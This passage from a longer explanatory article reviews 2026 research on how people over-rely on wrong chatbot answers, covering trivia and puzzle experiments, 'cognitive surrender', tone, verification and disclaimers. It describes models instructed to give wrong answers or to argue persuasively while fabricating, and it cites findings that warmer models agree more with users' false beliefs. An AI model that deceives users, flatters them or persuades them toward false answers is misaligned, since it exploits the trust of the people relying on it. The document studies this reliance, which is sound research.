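| Expected loss per unchecked answer | £10 | £2 |
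| Worth a £5 check? | Yes | No |
| Wrong answers | 100 | 20 |
| Wrong answers the reader acts on | 0 | 20 |
| Total cost to the reader | £5,000 in checks | £2,000 in losses |

The better model makes a fifth as many errors, but the reader now acts on 20 false answers instead of none. This can still be reasonable, because the reader saves £3,000. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* similarly warns that people might stop checking altogether if AI is accurate often enough, and that checking can use up the hours AI saves.

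The result is more harmful when someone else bears the loss. If each false answer also costs a customer £900, the full loss is £1,000, and a £5 check is worthwhile even when only 2% of answers are wrong. A worker who considers only their own £100 loss will skip it. Axios cites a March 2026 paper which found that service workers failed to check AI-generated content mainly because nobody was paying attention to the errors. In terms of the rule, this means the workers had little to lose from a mistake, however much it harmed other people.

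The stakes can matter more than the error rate. If 4% of review summaries wrongly make a £20 headlamp sound good, the expected loss is at most 80p, and many shoppers would reasonably skip the reviews. For a recipe that might produce chlorine gas, even a tiny chance of error justifies a minute's search.

To use the rule, a reader needs the share of answers that are wrong, not the hallucination rate. For Fable 5.2 on AA-Omniscience, the first is about 13% and the second is 57%. Even the right average may not apply to a particular question, since the models in *Humanity's First Exam* often failed one question and answered very similar ones perfectly. Personal experience helps little when errors are rare. If 2% of answers are wrong, a reader who checks 20 has about a 67% chance of finding no errors, and could easily conclude that the model doesn't make any. A reader who then stops checking can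 no longer discover the mistake that way.

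## Wrong answers to film questions and reasoning puzzles

Two teams published experiments in 2026 that tested how people treat false AI answers by controlling who saw them. One team asked people about small visual details in films and offered them an AI model's wrong answers. The other set reasoning puzzles and secretly controlled whether a chatbot solved them correctly. In both cases, people with access to AI were more confident than people without it, but did worse than that group when the AI was wrong.

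### Why the questions were about films

For *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) ran five online experiments with 3,132 people. They asked everyone the same six questions, including what colour the turtle is in the animated film *Momo* and what vehicle Monica drives in the Italian comedy *Like a Cat on a Highway*. Participants could always suspend judgment, by declining to answer or saying "I don't know", and some could also get an answer from an AI model.

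If a model is usually right, people have good reason to follow it and little reason to say "I don't know". The team therefore wanted questions the model would get wrong. Few people write about the colour of a cartoon turtle, so a model is likely to make one up, as DeepSeek-V3 did with Adam Kalai's birthday. The team used StepFun's Step 3.5 Flash model, which was easy to build into a survey. Asked three times about Monica's car, a Toyota Aygo, it answered a Fiat 500, an Alfa Romeo and a 1960 Fiat 600.

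In Study 1a, participants with AI access could send each question to the model. People without AI suspended judgment on 36% of the questions, compared with 6% for people with AI. About a tenth of the requests failed, so in Study 1b the team replaced the live model with saved answers and showed one of three at random to anyone who asked. The gap was larger in that study, at 44% without AI and 3% with it.

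Some of these suspended judgments don't reflect honest doubt, because the team counted blank boxes and random typing along with "I don't know". A hesitant "green?" counted as an answer. A bored participant who would have left the box empty could copy the model's answer instead, so part of the drop in suspended judgment may be a change in how people avoid effort.

### More wrong answers, more confidence

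In Study 2, the team also asked people how confident they were in each answer, on a scale from 0 to 100. These are the results for participants who had no money at stake, with the share of wrong answers worked out from the other two:

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 28% | 10% |
| "I don't know" | 17% | 1% |
| Wrong | 55% | 89% |
| Average confidence | 29.6 | 75.9 |

People gave 34 more wrong answers per 100 questions with AI than without it, 18 fewer right answers and 16 fewer replies of "I don't know". So only about half of the extra errors replaced an "I don't know", and the rest were on questions that people would have got right on their own.

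Without AI, average confidence was close to the share of right answers (29.6 against 28%). With AI it was about 66 points too high.

Judging by their scores, participants seem to have copied most of what they saw. The researchers accepted simple answers, such as "green" for the turtle, and two of the 18 saved suggestions would pass by that standard, so someone who copied every suggestion could expect to get about 11% right. Across Studies 2 to 4, participants who had AI and no money at stake got between 7% and 11% right.

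News coverage combined results from different groups of people. Constantin (2026), in *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident*, reports that "I don't know" answers fell from 44% to 3% while confidence rose from 30% to 76%. The drop in "I don't know" answers comes from Study 1b, which did not measure confidence. The rise in confidence comes from Study 2, where "I don't know" answers fell from 17% to 1%. Marcoccia and colleagues suspect that asking people how confident they were encouraged them to guess, which would explain why so few answered "I don't know" in Study 2 even without AI.

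### Payment and penalties

In the first two studies, participants had nothing to lose by guessing, because the penalty for a wrong answer was no greater than for "I don't know". Language models are in the same position on tests that give no credit for abstaining. To discourage guessing in Studies 2 to 4, the team paid half of the participants 10 cents for each right answer, deducted 10 cents for each wrong one and paid nothing for "I don't know". In Studies 3 and 4, every question came with a reminder of these terms.

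Study 4 also changed how people received the advice. It appeared automatically beside each question, as AI summaries now do in many search engines.

| | "I don't know", without AI | "I don't know", with AI | Right answers, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 2, unpaid | 17% | 1% | 10% |
| Study 2, paid | 21% | 2% | 17% |
| Study 3, unpaid | 32% | 2% | 11% |
| Study 3, paid | 41% | 8% | 16% |
| Study 4, unpaid | 35% | 1% | 7% |
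| Study 4, paid | 39% | 7% | 14% |

Unrequested advice reduced "I don't know" answers about as much as requested advice did. Paying people with AI helped them get more answers right in all three studies, probably because they relied on the AI less. In Study 3, paid participants asked for advice on an average of 4.53 of the six questions, compared with 5.27 for unpaid participants. But paid participants with AI still answered "I don't know" far less often than people without it, and they got fewer answers right.

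Marcoccia and colleagues predicted that payment would increase "I don't know" answers less when AI was available, but they did not find this in any of the three studies. In Study 3, payment raised the rate of these answers by 9 percentage points without AI and by 6 with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Under the payment rule, people with AI in Study 2 would have lost about 38 cents on average over the six questions, and people without AI about 7 cents. Anyone who answered "I don't know" to every question would have lost nothing. These sums are small, though the basic fee for taking part was only 30 pence. Larger stakes, or a risk to someone's reputation, might have a stronger effect.

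### A lower bar or higher confidence

Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that people need less confidence to reply when they have a fluent answer in front of them. People may instead need as much confidence as before, with the AI making them confident enough to reply.

Under the payment rule, as with the net score in AA-Omniscience, answering is worthwhile only if the chance of being right is above 50%. Paid participants with AI in Study 2 had an average confidence of 73.5, so answering was usually the right choice by their own estimate, but that estimate was wrong. People without AI averaged 37.7 and should have declined most questions, but they declined only 21%. If anything, it was the group without AI that answered too readily for how sure they felt.

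To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to compare how often equally confident people answer with and without AI. The published analyses do not include this comparison. The remedy depends on which explanation is right, because a reminder that "I don't know" is acceptable might help people whose threshold for answering has dropped, but it would do little for people who sincerely believe a wrong answer.

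### Whether participants were right to trust the model

Newer models did much better when the team put the same questions to ChatGPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in July 2026. By the team's assessment, all three failed the question about Monica's vehicle. On the other five questions, 13 of their 15 answers match ones that the researchers accepted. Claude gave the other two, describing the turtle's shell as purple and saying that the pirate ship in *Asterix and Obelix* has no single figurehead.

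That makes 13 right answers out of 18, or 72%. Participants did not know which model they were using, and nobody told them whether its answers were right. If they expected it to perform like a leading chatbot, an average confidence of 76 was about right. Marcoccia and colleagues argue that the sharp drop in "I don't know" answers can't reflect sensible delegation, because the advice was usually wrong. But participants had no way of knowing that, and it can be sensible to delegate even when the result is bad.

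The loss of right answers is better evidence of overreliance. In the film experiments, many people who would have answered correctly on their own gave a wrong answer after seeing the model's. By contrast, people usually give other people's advice too little weight, moving only about a third of the way towards it when they revise an estimate. But most of those who lost a right answer probably remembered the film only faintly, since people without AI were not very confident either.

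### Puzzles with a tempting wrong answer

Participants can check the answer to a puzzle by reasoning, but they can't work out the colour of a turtle that way. In the best-known such puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. The right answer is 5 cents.

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave seven reworded puzzles of this type to 1,372 people across three experiments and a small additional online sample. Participants with AI access could choose to chat with OpenAI's GPT-4o beside each puzzle. Hidden instructions made GPT-4o give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, each with a short explanation. The choice was random for each puzzle, so the same person received both right and wrong advice.

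In Study 1, 359 people took part in a laboratory:

| | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| No AI available | 45.8% |
| AI available and set to be right | 71.0% |
| AI available and set to be wrong | 31.5% |

Shaw and Nave summarise the changes as +25 and −15 percentage points, although the second works out at 14.3 points. Participants opened the chat on just over half of the puzzles, and both figures include the puzzles on which they didn't.

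Access to the AI also raised people's confidence in their answers from 65.3% to 77.0%, even though about half of its advice was wrong. People assigned more wrong answers were not significantly less confident than those assigned fewer.

### Cognitive surrender

Shaw and Nave call this behaviour "cognitive surrender", meaning that someone adopts an AI's answer with little scrutiny, as if it were their own. They contrast it with cognitive offloading, such as using a calculator, where the person hands over a limited task but stays in charge of the reasoning. The idea is part of a larger theory that adds AI as a third system of thought to the two that psychologists often describe, fast intuition and slow deliberation, but the experimental results don't depend on that theory.

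Shaw and Nave measured surrender by its outcome. They counted participants as surrendering if they opened the chat, got a wrong answer and submitted it, and as offloading if they rejected the wrong answer and solved the puzzle.

This measure overstates how often the AI changed someone's mind. The chatbot's wrong answer was always the intuitive one, and people without AI failed more than half of the puzzles. A participant who had already thought of 10 cents and then saw the chatbot give the same answer would count as surrendering, even though the AI had changed nothing. Schemmer and colleagues' ratios exclude such cases, but they require participants' initial answers, which Shaw and Nave did not collect. The drop of 14.3 points relative to people without AI is therefore a better measure of the harm.

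Surrender is also hard to distinguish from a failed check, because a participant might have read the chatbot's explanation carefully and found it convincing. Still, anyone who added up the prices of the bat and the ball would have caught the error, so many people probably didn't check at all.

People were more likely to follow wrong advice if they trusted AI more, and less likely to if they scored higher on a short intelligence test. The experiments did not vary trust, so they can't show how much of this behaviour it causes, although the headline of Dolan (2026), *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to “cognitive surrender,” study finds*, presents it as the cause. Participants also filled in the trust questionnaire after the puzzles, so using the chatbot may have affected how much trust they reported.

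### How often people followed wrong advice

The Next Web's *Wharton researchers coined ‘cognitive surrender’* reports that people accept wrong AI answers 80% of the time. The paper contains several rates, which cover different cases:

| Wrong answer followed | Cases counted |
|---|---|
| 79.8% | Study 1, when the participant had opened the chat |
| 73.2% | All studies together, when the participant had opened the chat |
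| 57.9% | The same, for people who received payment and feedback |
| About 42% | Study 1, all puzzles with the AI set to be wrong, whether or not the participant opened the chat |

The last rate is 79.8% multiplied by 52.8%, the share of those puzzles on which people opened the chat. The 80% figure is accurate for people who consulted the chatbot in one experiment, but 73.2% is a better summary of the research as a whole. In Study 1, people who consulted the chatbot followed it 92.7% of the time when it was right, so they distinguished good advice from bad to some extent.

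### Time pressure, incentives and feedback

In Study 2, Shaw and Nave gave some participants only 30 seconds for each puzzle. On puzzles without AI, the time limit reduced accuracy from 46.9% to 32.6%. People who used the chatbot at least twice also did worse under the limit. They still solved 71.3% of the puzzles when its advice was right, but only 12.1% when it was wrong.

The time limit did not clearly make people more likely to accept wrong advice. Those who opened the chat followed the wrong advice 72.3% of the time with the limit and 74.6% without it. But people who rejected a wrong answer under time pressure often failed to find the right one. In the combined analysis of all the studies, only 6.2% of consultations with wrong advice under time pressure ended in a correct answer.

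Some participants in Study 3 could earn 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and learned immediately after each puzzle whether they had solved it. They rejected wrong advice 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% for participants who had neither these rewards nor feedback. They also followed right advice slightly more often (92.2% against 87.6%), so they were better at telling right advice from wrong.

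Even so, wrong advice remained harmful:

| Puzzles solved in Study 3 | No payment or feedback | Payment and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 42.4% | 64.2% |
| AI set to be right | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| AI set to be wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |

Payment and feedback improved the results in every row, but the gap between working without AI and getting a wrong answer from it grew from 11.7 to 18.7 points. Motivated people solve more puzzles alone, so a wrong AI answer can mislead them on more puzzles they would have solved. The results without AI come from one puzzle per person, so these gaps are less certain than the other comparisons.

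Study 3 can't show whether payment or feedback made the difference, because the same people got both. Payment gives people a reason to check the chatbot's answers, and feedback lets them see that it can be wrong. In the film experiments, people received payment without feedback, and the improvement was modest.

### Feedback on its own

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested the effect of feedback separately. In their third experiment, 420 psychology students answered 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then received AI advice on five of them. For the first four, the assistant was either always right or always wrong. On the fifth, it always argued against a correct answer that the student had felt about 95% sure of. Only some students were told the correct answer after each question.

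The table shows how often students gave up their right answer to the fifth question:

| | Assistant right four times before | Assistant wrong four times before |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation, no feedback | 38% | 48% |
| One-line hint, with feedback | 25% | 6% |
| One-line hint, no feedback | 19% | 16% |

With feedback, students learned to discount an assistant that had always been wrong. Without feedback, the assistant's record made no clear difference, and the gap between 38% and 48% could easily be chance. In an earlier experiment by the same team, students who got no feedback rated an always-wrong assistant as making more errors than an always-right one, but they followed both equally often.

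Feedback also had a drawback. Students who had seen the assistant get four answers right were the most likely to abandon their own correct answer to the fifth question when the assistant disagreed. Most users of a good chatbot are in a similar position, since their experience gives them sound reasons to trust it but doesn't help them predict when it will fail.

These rates probably don't apply to ordinary chatbots, because Jones and colleagues instructed the model to be as persuasive as possible and allowed it to make things up. A one-line hint that simply stated the answer persuaded far fewer students than a conversation did. But with both the hint and the conversation, the assistant's record mattered only when students had feedback.

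### Whether people would do better without AI

These experiments can show how people respond to an AI's errors, but they don't measure whether using AI makes people more or less accurate in everyday life. That also depends on how often the AI is wrong. The researchers set that rate in the experiments, while real error rates vary widely between models and questions.

The puzzle experiments allow a rough calculation, because they include right advice as well as wrong. If q is the share of puzzles on which the AI is right, the results of Study 1 give:

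accuracy with AI = q × 71.0% + (1 − q) × 31.5%

People without AI solved 45.8% of the puzzles, so access to AI would raise accuracy if the AI is right more than about 36% of the time. With an AI that is right 90% of the time, people would solve about 67%. By the same calculation, the break-even point in Study 3 is about 31% for people without payment or feedback and about 53% for people with both. People who do well alone need a more reliable AI to benefit from it.

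This assumes that people would consult and follow the AI equally often no matter how reliable it was. That is plausible for people who get no feedback, given what Jones and colleagues found, but less plausible for people who do.

That calculation can't be done for the film questions because the AI's answers were nearly always wrong. The experiments show the harm when people give up "I don't know" for a bad answer, but they can't show how much people would benefit from good ones. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether people give up "I don't know" just as often when the advice is usually right. If they do, many would give a correct answer where they would otherwise have given none.

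Higher accuracy would not necessarily bring better judgment. In Shaw and Nave's first study, the AI was right about half of the time. People with access to it solved about 51% of the puzzles, roughly 5 points more than people without it, but their confidence was almost 12 points higher, so they overestimated their own accuracy by more.

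## Fluent wording, friendly tone and warning labels

When Jones and colleagues gave students wrong advice, a chatbot that argued for it in conversation persuaded far more of them than a one-line hint did. But the conversation also supplied reasons for the wrong answer, so the chatbot's style may not explain the difference. Communication scientists at Radboud University in the Netherlands tested style separately in 2026. Participants, who had all passed a quiz on *The Lord of the Rings*, read conversations with a chatbot that was either fluent or curt, and either accurate or inaccurate.

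According to Radboud University's *ChatGPT and other AI chatbots*, users rated an eloquent chatbot that gave false information just as highly as a curt one that gave correct answers. Two quite different patterns could produce that tie, as these invented ratings on a seven-point scale show:

| Chatbot | Readers value both accuracy and fluency | Readers respond to neither |
|---|---|---|
| Fluent and accurate | 6 | 5 |
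| Fluent and inaccurate | 5 | 5 |
| Curt and accurate | 5 | 5 |
| Curt and inaccurate | 4 | 5 |

In the first pattern, errors lower readers' rating of the chatbot by a point and fluency raises it by a point, while in the second neither affects the rating. According to the university's headline, fluent language made the faulty chatbot as credible as the flawless one, which fits the first pattern. If that is right, even people who know a subject will forgive a chatbot some errors because it writes well. Fluency probably has more influence on people who don't know the subject, because they can't lower their rating for errors they haven't noticed.

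However, a person's rating of a chatbot doesn't measure whether they believe each answer. A fan who spotted a wrong name could still find the chatbot credible overall, or could start to doubt its other answers.

### Conversational answers about health

In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar tested whether a conversational style makes people believe false health information. They told 477 online participants that they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each picked a question from a list and sent it to the assistant, which replied with false information in either a more or a less conversational style.

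People found false information more credible when the assistant was more conversational, even when the information was blatantly false (McVerry, 2026, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*). One of the false claims was that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy in treating cancer.

Sundar's explanation is that a conversational reply seems tailored to the user because it addresses their exact question. Many people assume that machines lack intuition and a human touch, and participants held this assumption less strongly after a more conversational reply. *Conversational presentation mode increases credibility judgements during information search with ChatGPT* (Anderl, Klein and colleagues, 2024) reported an earlier experiment in which people judged information as more credible in a conversation than in static text such as a Wikipedia article.

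Liao and Sundar gave all their participants false information, so we can't tell from their result whether a conversational style also makes true information more credible, though it may well. If it does, the style would be harmful in a chatbot that is usually wrong but could be useful in one that is usually right and that people trust too little.

### Warm chatbots

In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions. Beside each question was a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, with its answer already on the screen. Each person saw three right answers and three wrong ones. For example, on the question of which single man-eating animal has killed the most people, the right answer was the Champawat tigress and the wrong one was the *Anopheles* mosquito, which is a type of animal and not a single one.

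The team had difficulty finding questions that a current chatbot would plausibly get wrong. They had planned to collect questions that earlier models had failed, but newer models answered most of them correctly, so the team wrote five of the six questions themselves.

About half the participants got a neutral chatbot and the rest got a warm one. The team made the warm answers by having a model rewrite the neutral ones with emojis and emotional words. Each warm answer began with "Amazing question!" and ended with an offer to explore the topic further. The facts stayed the same, so any difference in how people responded should come from the tone.

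The table shows how the warm tone changed the odds of each outcome, calculated from the published statistical models. The p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if tone had no effect. Researchers usually call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05.

| Outcome | Odds with the warm chatbot, compared with the neutral one | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeing with a wrong answer | 2.1 times as high | 0.030 |
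| Agreeing with a right answer | 1.9 times as high | 0.057 |
| Answering correctly when the chatbot was wrong | 0.75 times as high | 0.347 |
| Answering correctly overall | 1.2 times as high | 0.225 |

The first row means that an otherwise average participant's chance of agreeing with a wrong answer rose from about a third to about a half. Yazan and colleagues conclude that warmth increases overreliance. But agreement with right answers rose by almost as much, though that increase narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance. The simplest reading is that a warm tone made people agree more with whatever the chatbot told them. That would be a failure of what Lee and See call resolution, because trust rose without any change in the chatbot's reliability.

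People agreed with more wrong answers, but it is unclear whether this made them less accurate. Each question had four options, so some people who accepted the chatbot's wrong answer would have picked another wrong one anyway. The estimated effect on accuracy is negative but too uncertain to rely on.

The comparison may also understate the effect of tone, because participants found even the neutral chatbot fairly warm. On a seven-point scale of warmth, they rated it 4.78 on average, which is above the midpoint, and rated the warm chatbot 5.66.

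A warm chatbot may also make more mistakes. The University of Oxford's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* (2026) reports that models trained to be warmer had error rates 10 to 30 percentage points higher on tasks such as giving medical advice and correcting conspiracy theories. They were also about 40% more likely to agree with a user's false belief, and their accuracy fell most when users expressed sadness or other emotions. Lujain Ibrahim, one of the researchers, notes that people also find it hard to be very friendly while telling someone a difficult truth.

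These two effects multiply. If a neutral chatbot is wrong 10% of the time and users accept a third of its wrong answers, they will accept about 33 false answers in every 1,000. If warmth raises the error rate to 20% and users accept half of the wrong answers, they will accept 100. The higher error rate comes from the bottom of the Oxford range, but the acceptance rates come from deliberately difficult questions, so the example shows only how the effects combine.

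### A polite chatbot that misled fewer people

One experiment seems to contradict these findings. In *Polite AI mitigates user susceptibility to AI hallucinations*, Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin gave 196 students a difficult quiz of 30 multiple-choice questions. Some students had no help, some had a simulated chatbot with a neutral tone, and some had the same chatbot with a polite tone. For nine randomly chosen questions, the chatbot gave a false answer that matched one of the wrong options. After each question, students learned whether they were right.

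Students with the polite chatbot accepted its false answers less often than students with the neutral one, at reported rates of 20% and 25%. They chose the chatbot's correct answers at rates of 62% with the polite chatbot and 64% with the neutral one.

These rates can't be shares of the 9 false answers and the 21 correct ones, as a reader would naturally assume. With the polite chatbot, 62% of 21 questions is about 13 right answers. Avoiding 80% of the nine false answers would add about seven more at best, for a total of 20 out of 30, or 67%. But those students averaged 69%. The numbers do fit if each rate is a share of all 30 questions, and in that case students followed false answers far more often than the published rates suggest:

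| | Neutral chatbot | Polite chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers followed | 91% | 89% |
| False answers followed | 83% | 67% |
| Quiz score | 68% | 69% |

The effect of politeness is fairly large when recalculated from the group averages, although Pak and colleagues call it modest. Politeness reduced the share of false answers that students followed by about 17 percentage points. The paper also scores how well students told true answers from false ones, on a scale from 0.5 (chance) to 1 (perfect). The published scores are 0.79 for the neutral chatbot and 0.80 for the polite one, while the recalculated scores are about 0.64 and 0.73. Students were therefore worse at telling true answers from false ones than the published scores suggest, but politeness helped them more.

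The quiz scores of the two chatbot groups hardly differ because the chatbot gave false answers to only nine questions, and students with the polite version also rejected slightly more of its correct answers. Students without a chatbot scored 39%, so both versions helped a lot. But a student who always followed the chatbot would have scored 70%, slightly above the average in either chatbot group.

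### Whether the results conflict

Politeness and warmth mean different things in these experiments. Yazan and colleagues made their chatbot enthusiastic, while Pak and colleagues added "politeness markers", phrases that soften a statement so that it doesn't make the listener feel ignorant. These markers made the text read oddly. In their published example, the question is who designed Hearst Castle, a mansion in California. The right answer is the architect Julia Morgan, but the false answer credits Giancarlo Fabbroni, an invented Italian immigrant.

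The neutral version of this falsehood is a smooth story about a struggling artist who worked nights and weekends and died penniless. For the polite version, the researchers asked a language model to add two politeness markers and make the text less conversational and more like an encyclopedia entry. The resulting biography includes the phrase "With respect" in the middle and ends with "New light on his forgotten instrumental credit warrants polite further inquiry."

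That sentence is awkward, and it also suggests that the claim needs checking. Students found the quiz more mentally demanding with the polite chatbot (4.71 versus 3.75), which Pak and colleagues interpret as a sign that they paid closer attention. They add that the polite tone may have been unfamiliar. Awkward wording would explain the extra effort just as well as politeness.

| | Liao and Sundar | Yazan and colleagues | Pak and colleagues |
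|---|---|---|---|
| Participants who used a chatbot | 477 | 199 | 120 |
| Difference in tone | More or less conversational | Enthusiastic, with emojis, or neutral | With or without politeness markers |
| Share of answers that were false | All | Half | 30% |
| Effect of the friendlier version | People found false information more credible | People agreed more with false answers | Students followed fewer false answers |

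If the published example is typical, the results may not conflict, because in all three experiments the version that sounded more like natural conversation misled people more easily. But the example is only one of 30 questions, and the experiments differ in other ways. For instance, the students in Pak and colleagues' experiment discovered the chatbot's errors as they went along, so they had a reason to become cautious. A direct test would give people courteous answers in both smooth and awkward prose and keep everything else the same.

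### Why good wording is a poor guide

In *On trusting chatbots* (2025), the philosopher P. D. Magnus asks how readers should decide whether to believe a chatbot's answer. Magnus reviews the strategies people use with more familiar sources and argues that chatbots present a new challenge because those strategies do not carry over to them.

A false answer such as the one about Fabbroni shows why. Someone reading an unfamiliar website might consider who wrote it, how well written and plausible it is, and whether the parts they can check are right. A chatbot's answer has no author with a reputation to lose. Its false statements are usually as polished and plausible as its true ones, and the errors Kelly and colleagues found were too unevenly spread for a few spot checks to reveal much.

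A person's fluency can be a useful cue to whether they are right. Suppose a student in an oral exam gets half of the answers right, and speaks fluently when giving 80% of the right answers but only 20% of the wrong ones. A fluent answer from this student has an 80% chance of being right. If a language model is also right half of the time but is equally fluent when it is wrong, a fluent answer from it has only a 50% chance of being right, so its fluency is not evidence that it is right. An examiner who judged the model's fluent answers as they judge the student's would be 30 percentage points too confident.

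People seem to depend on such cues more when the material is harder to assess. In a study from December 2025, evaluators judged several language models' work on interdisciplinary tasks over three rounds, and they relied more on surface cues as the tasks grew denser. The researchers describe a shift from plain factual mistakes to errors concealed by fluent language, coherent structure and plausible-looking citations. This reliance is understandable, because checking a dense answer takes much longer than noticing that it is well organised, but dense answers are also the ones that most need checking.

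In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, people who said they were more familiar with a topic agreed more often with the chatbot's wrong answers and were less likely to answer those questions correctly. They were probably relying on half-remembered facts. The team had chosen wrong answers that often appear in search results, so these would have sounded familiar.

### Who checks the answer

A reader who can't judge an answer by its wording can look it up. Yazan and colleagues made this easy with a button beside each question that opened a Google search for it. Participants could also use any other website or chatbot, and a browser extension recorded which pages they visited.

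Most of the 199 participants either visited at least one ordinary website for each of the six questions (82 people, or 41%) or visited none at all (63 people, or 32%). Some of those 63 consulted another AI tool or asked the chatbot a follow-up question. Only 13% of all participants did none of these three things.

Neither the accuracy of the chatbot's answer nor its tone had a detectable effect on whether people checked it. The main influence was people's general trust in chatbots, and those with more trust were much less likely to visit other websites. People were also somewhat more likely to look elsewhere when they thought a question was too hard for the chatbot.

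That judgment of difficulty was not very useful. People who considered a question hard for the chatbot were much more likely to reject its answer, whether it was right or wrong, and were slightly less accurate overall. However, participants gave these ratings after answering, so some may have called a question hard because they had already decided that the chatbot was wrong.

Constant checking made sense in this experiment because half of the answers were wrong. With an ordinary chatbot, it would take a lot of time. Yazan and colleagues cite an estimate that 88% of utterances in information-seeking conversations contain a claim worth checking. Readers won't check them all, so they need to choose well, but the participants' choices were unrelated to which answers were false.

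Participants probably also checked more than people do in everyday life, because they had a search button in front of them, were paid for their answers and used an extension that recorded their browsing.

### Whether checking helped

People who visited more ordinary websites were no more accurate than people who visited fewer. The team had deliberately chosen questions with confusing search results and had taken the wrong options from those results, so this does not show that searching the web is useless. Searching might work better for questions with clearer results, such as the colour of a cartoon turtle. It can do harm when most of the results are wrong. Yazan and colleagues cite five earlier experiments on false news, in which searching online made people 18% to 22% more likely to rate a false or misleading article as true.

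People who consulted more AI sources, such as another chatbot or Google's AI summaries, were more accurate overall. The benefit was clear only when the first chatbot was right, so the additional sources seem to have helped mainly by making people more willing to accept correct answers. There is little evidence that they helped people catch false ones. Two chatbots can easily make the same mistake if both learned from the same misleading pages. Participants chose their own sources, so those who consulted several AI tools may have differed from the others in ways that affected their accuracy.

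People who said they knew more about AI and chatbots were more likely to answer correctly when the chatbot was wrong, and knowing more made no clear difference when it was right. Such knowledge is more useful than general distrust, which helped people reject wrong answers but also made them reject right ones.

Liao and Sundar tested a simpler way to check. Some participants saw a button that let them find out whether evidence supported the health assistant's reply. One group could choose whether to click it, while another had to click it before continuing. Nearly half of those given the choice clicked. People who verified the information were less likely to accept the false claims.

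The group that had to click provides the better evidence, because people who choose to check may already be more sceptical. Even for that group, the experiment shows only that people believe a false claim less after a check contradicts it. The researchers could build a check that gave the right verdict because they knew which claims were false, but a chatbot company's check would have to work on claims nobody has examined in advance. Users who had to click a button after every answer might also start clicking without reading.

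### Warnings and disclaimers

Many chatbots display a standing reminder that they can make mistakes. The reminder takes almost no effort to add and doesn't slow anyone down, but the evidence that it works is mixed.

The most encouraging result comes from an early study by Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024), which showed 419 people answers that were genuine, contained a minor hallucination or contained a major one. Some participants also saw a warning that the answers might be inaccurate. Even without the warning, people could tell the answers apart to some extent, rating genuine ones as most truthful and major hallucinations as least truthful. The warning made them better at detecting hallucinations and did not significantly reduce how truthful they found the genuine answers.

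That result is better than one might expect, because the same warning on every answer doesn't show which ones are false and could have made people doubt them all a little more. The warning may have worked by making people read more carefully. But these participants were already rating each answer for accuracy, which people rarely do when they use a chatbot for their own purposes.

An experiment published in 2026 found no such benefit. The researchers had 508 people use a chatbot that gave information about nanoparticles in sunscreen, and tested the effect of a disclaimer that its training data were uncertain. The disclaimer did not significantly affect how trustworthy people found the chatbot or how credible they found the information, and their existing attitudes mattered much more.

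An experiment of that size with two equal groups would usually detect a difference of about a quarter of a standard deviation, so the disclaimer could have had a small effect but probably not a large one. The result also doesn't directly contradict the earlier one, because Nahar and colleagues measured whether people could tell false answers from true ones, while the sunscreen experiment measured overall trust. A warning could make people better at spotting false answers without changing their overall trust much.

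Many people may not notice a label. *Marking an informational text as AI-generated does not influence its ratings* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a German online experiment in which people read a short text about nutrition. A note that AI had written the text made little difference to their ratings, but only about 42% of those who saw the note reported afterwards that the text had mentioned a source. If only that share noticed the label, and it lowered their ratings by half a point, the average would fall by only about 0.2 points.

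People do sometimes respond to the source of information. In a second sunscreen experiment, with 1,059 people, the same researchers presented the information as coming from either a scientist or an AI chatbot. People found the scientist more trustworthy and the scientist's information more credible. The speaker's identity is much harder to overlook than a note beside a text. "AI-generated" also doesn't mean "this may be wrong", so a reader who trusts AI has no reason to give a text a lower rating because of that label.

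Liao and Sundar's experiment included both a warning and a check, which allows a more direct comparison. One group saw only a small icon warning that the information might be incorrect. The icon alone did not make people more sceptical, and trust in the assistant fell only among people who clicked a verification button. A possible reason, offered by Pak and colleagues, is that a standing warning depends on users remembering to be careful each time they read an answer.

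A warning that appeared only on doubtful answers would show readers which ones to check first, as a numerical confidence score is meant to do. But if it missed a false answer, readers might trust that answer more because it had no warning.

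## How sure the model is and how sure readers become

As a language model writes, it assigns probabilities to the possible next words, and these carry some information about which of its answers are doubtful. Users normally see only the text. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how much of that information reaches readers. The models' internal probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, but people who read the models' explanations could tell them apart only slightly better than chance.

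The study used GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM2 and GPT-4o-mini. All three are now old, so we can't infer much about current models from the size of their errors. The method would work for any model whose probabilities researchers can read.

### Two kinds of confidence

For GPT-3.5 and PaLM2, the team used multiple-choice questions on subjects such as physics and world history. They took the probability the model gave to each answer letter, A, B, C and D, and scaled the four probabilities to add up to 1. For example, if the raw probabilities were 0.40, 0.24, 0.10 and 0.06, which add up to 0.80, the first would become 0.40 ÷ 0.80, or 0.50. The letter with the highest probability was the model's answer, and its scaled probability was the model's confidence.

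The trivia questions had no fixed options, so GPT-4o-mini first wrote a short answer to each. The researchers then showed it the question with its answer and asked whether the answer was true or false. They used the probability it gave to "true", relative to "false", as its confidence.

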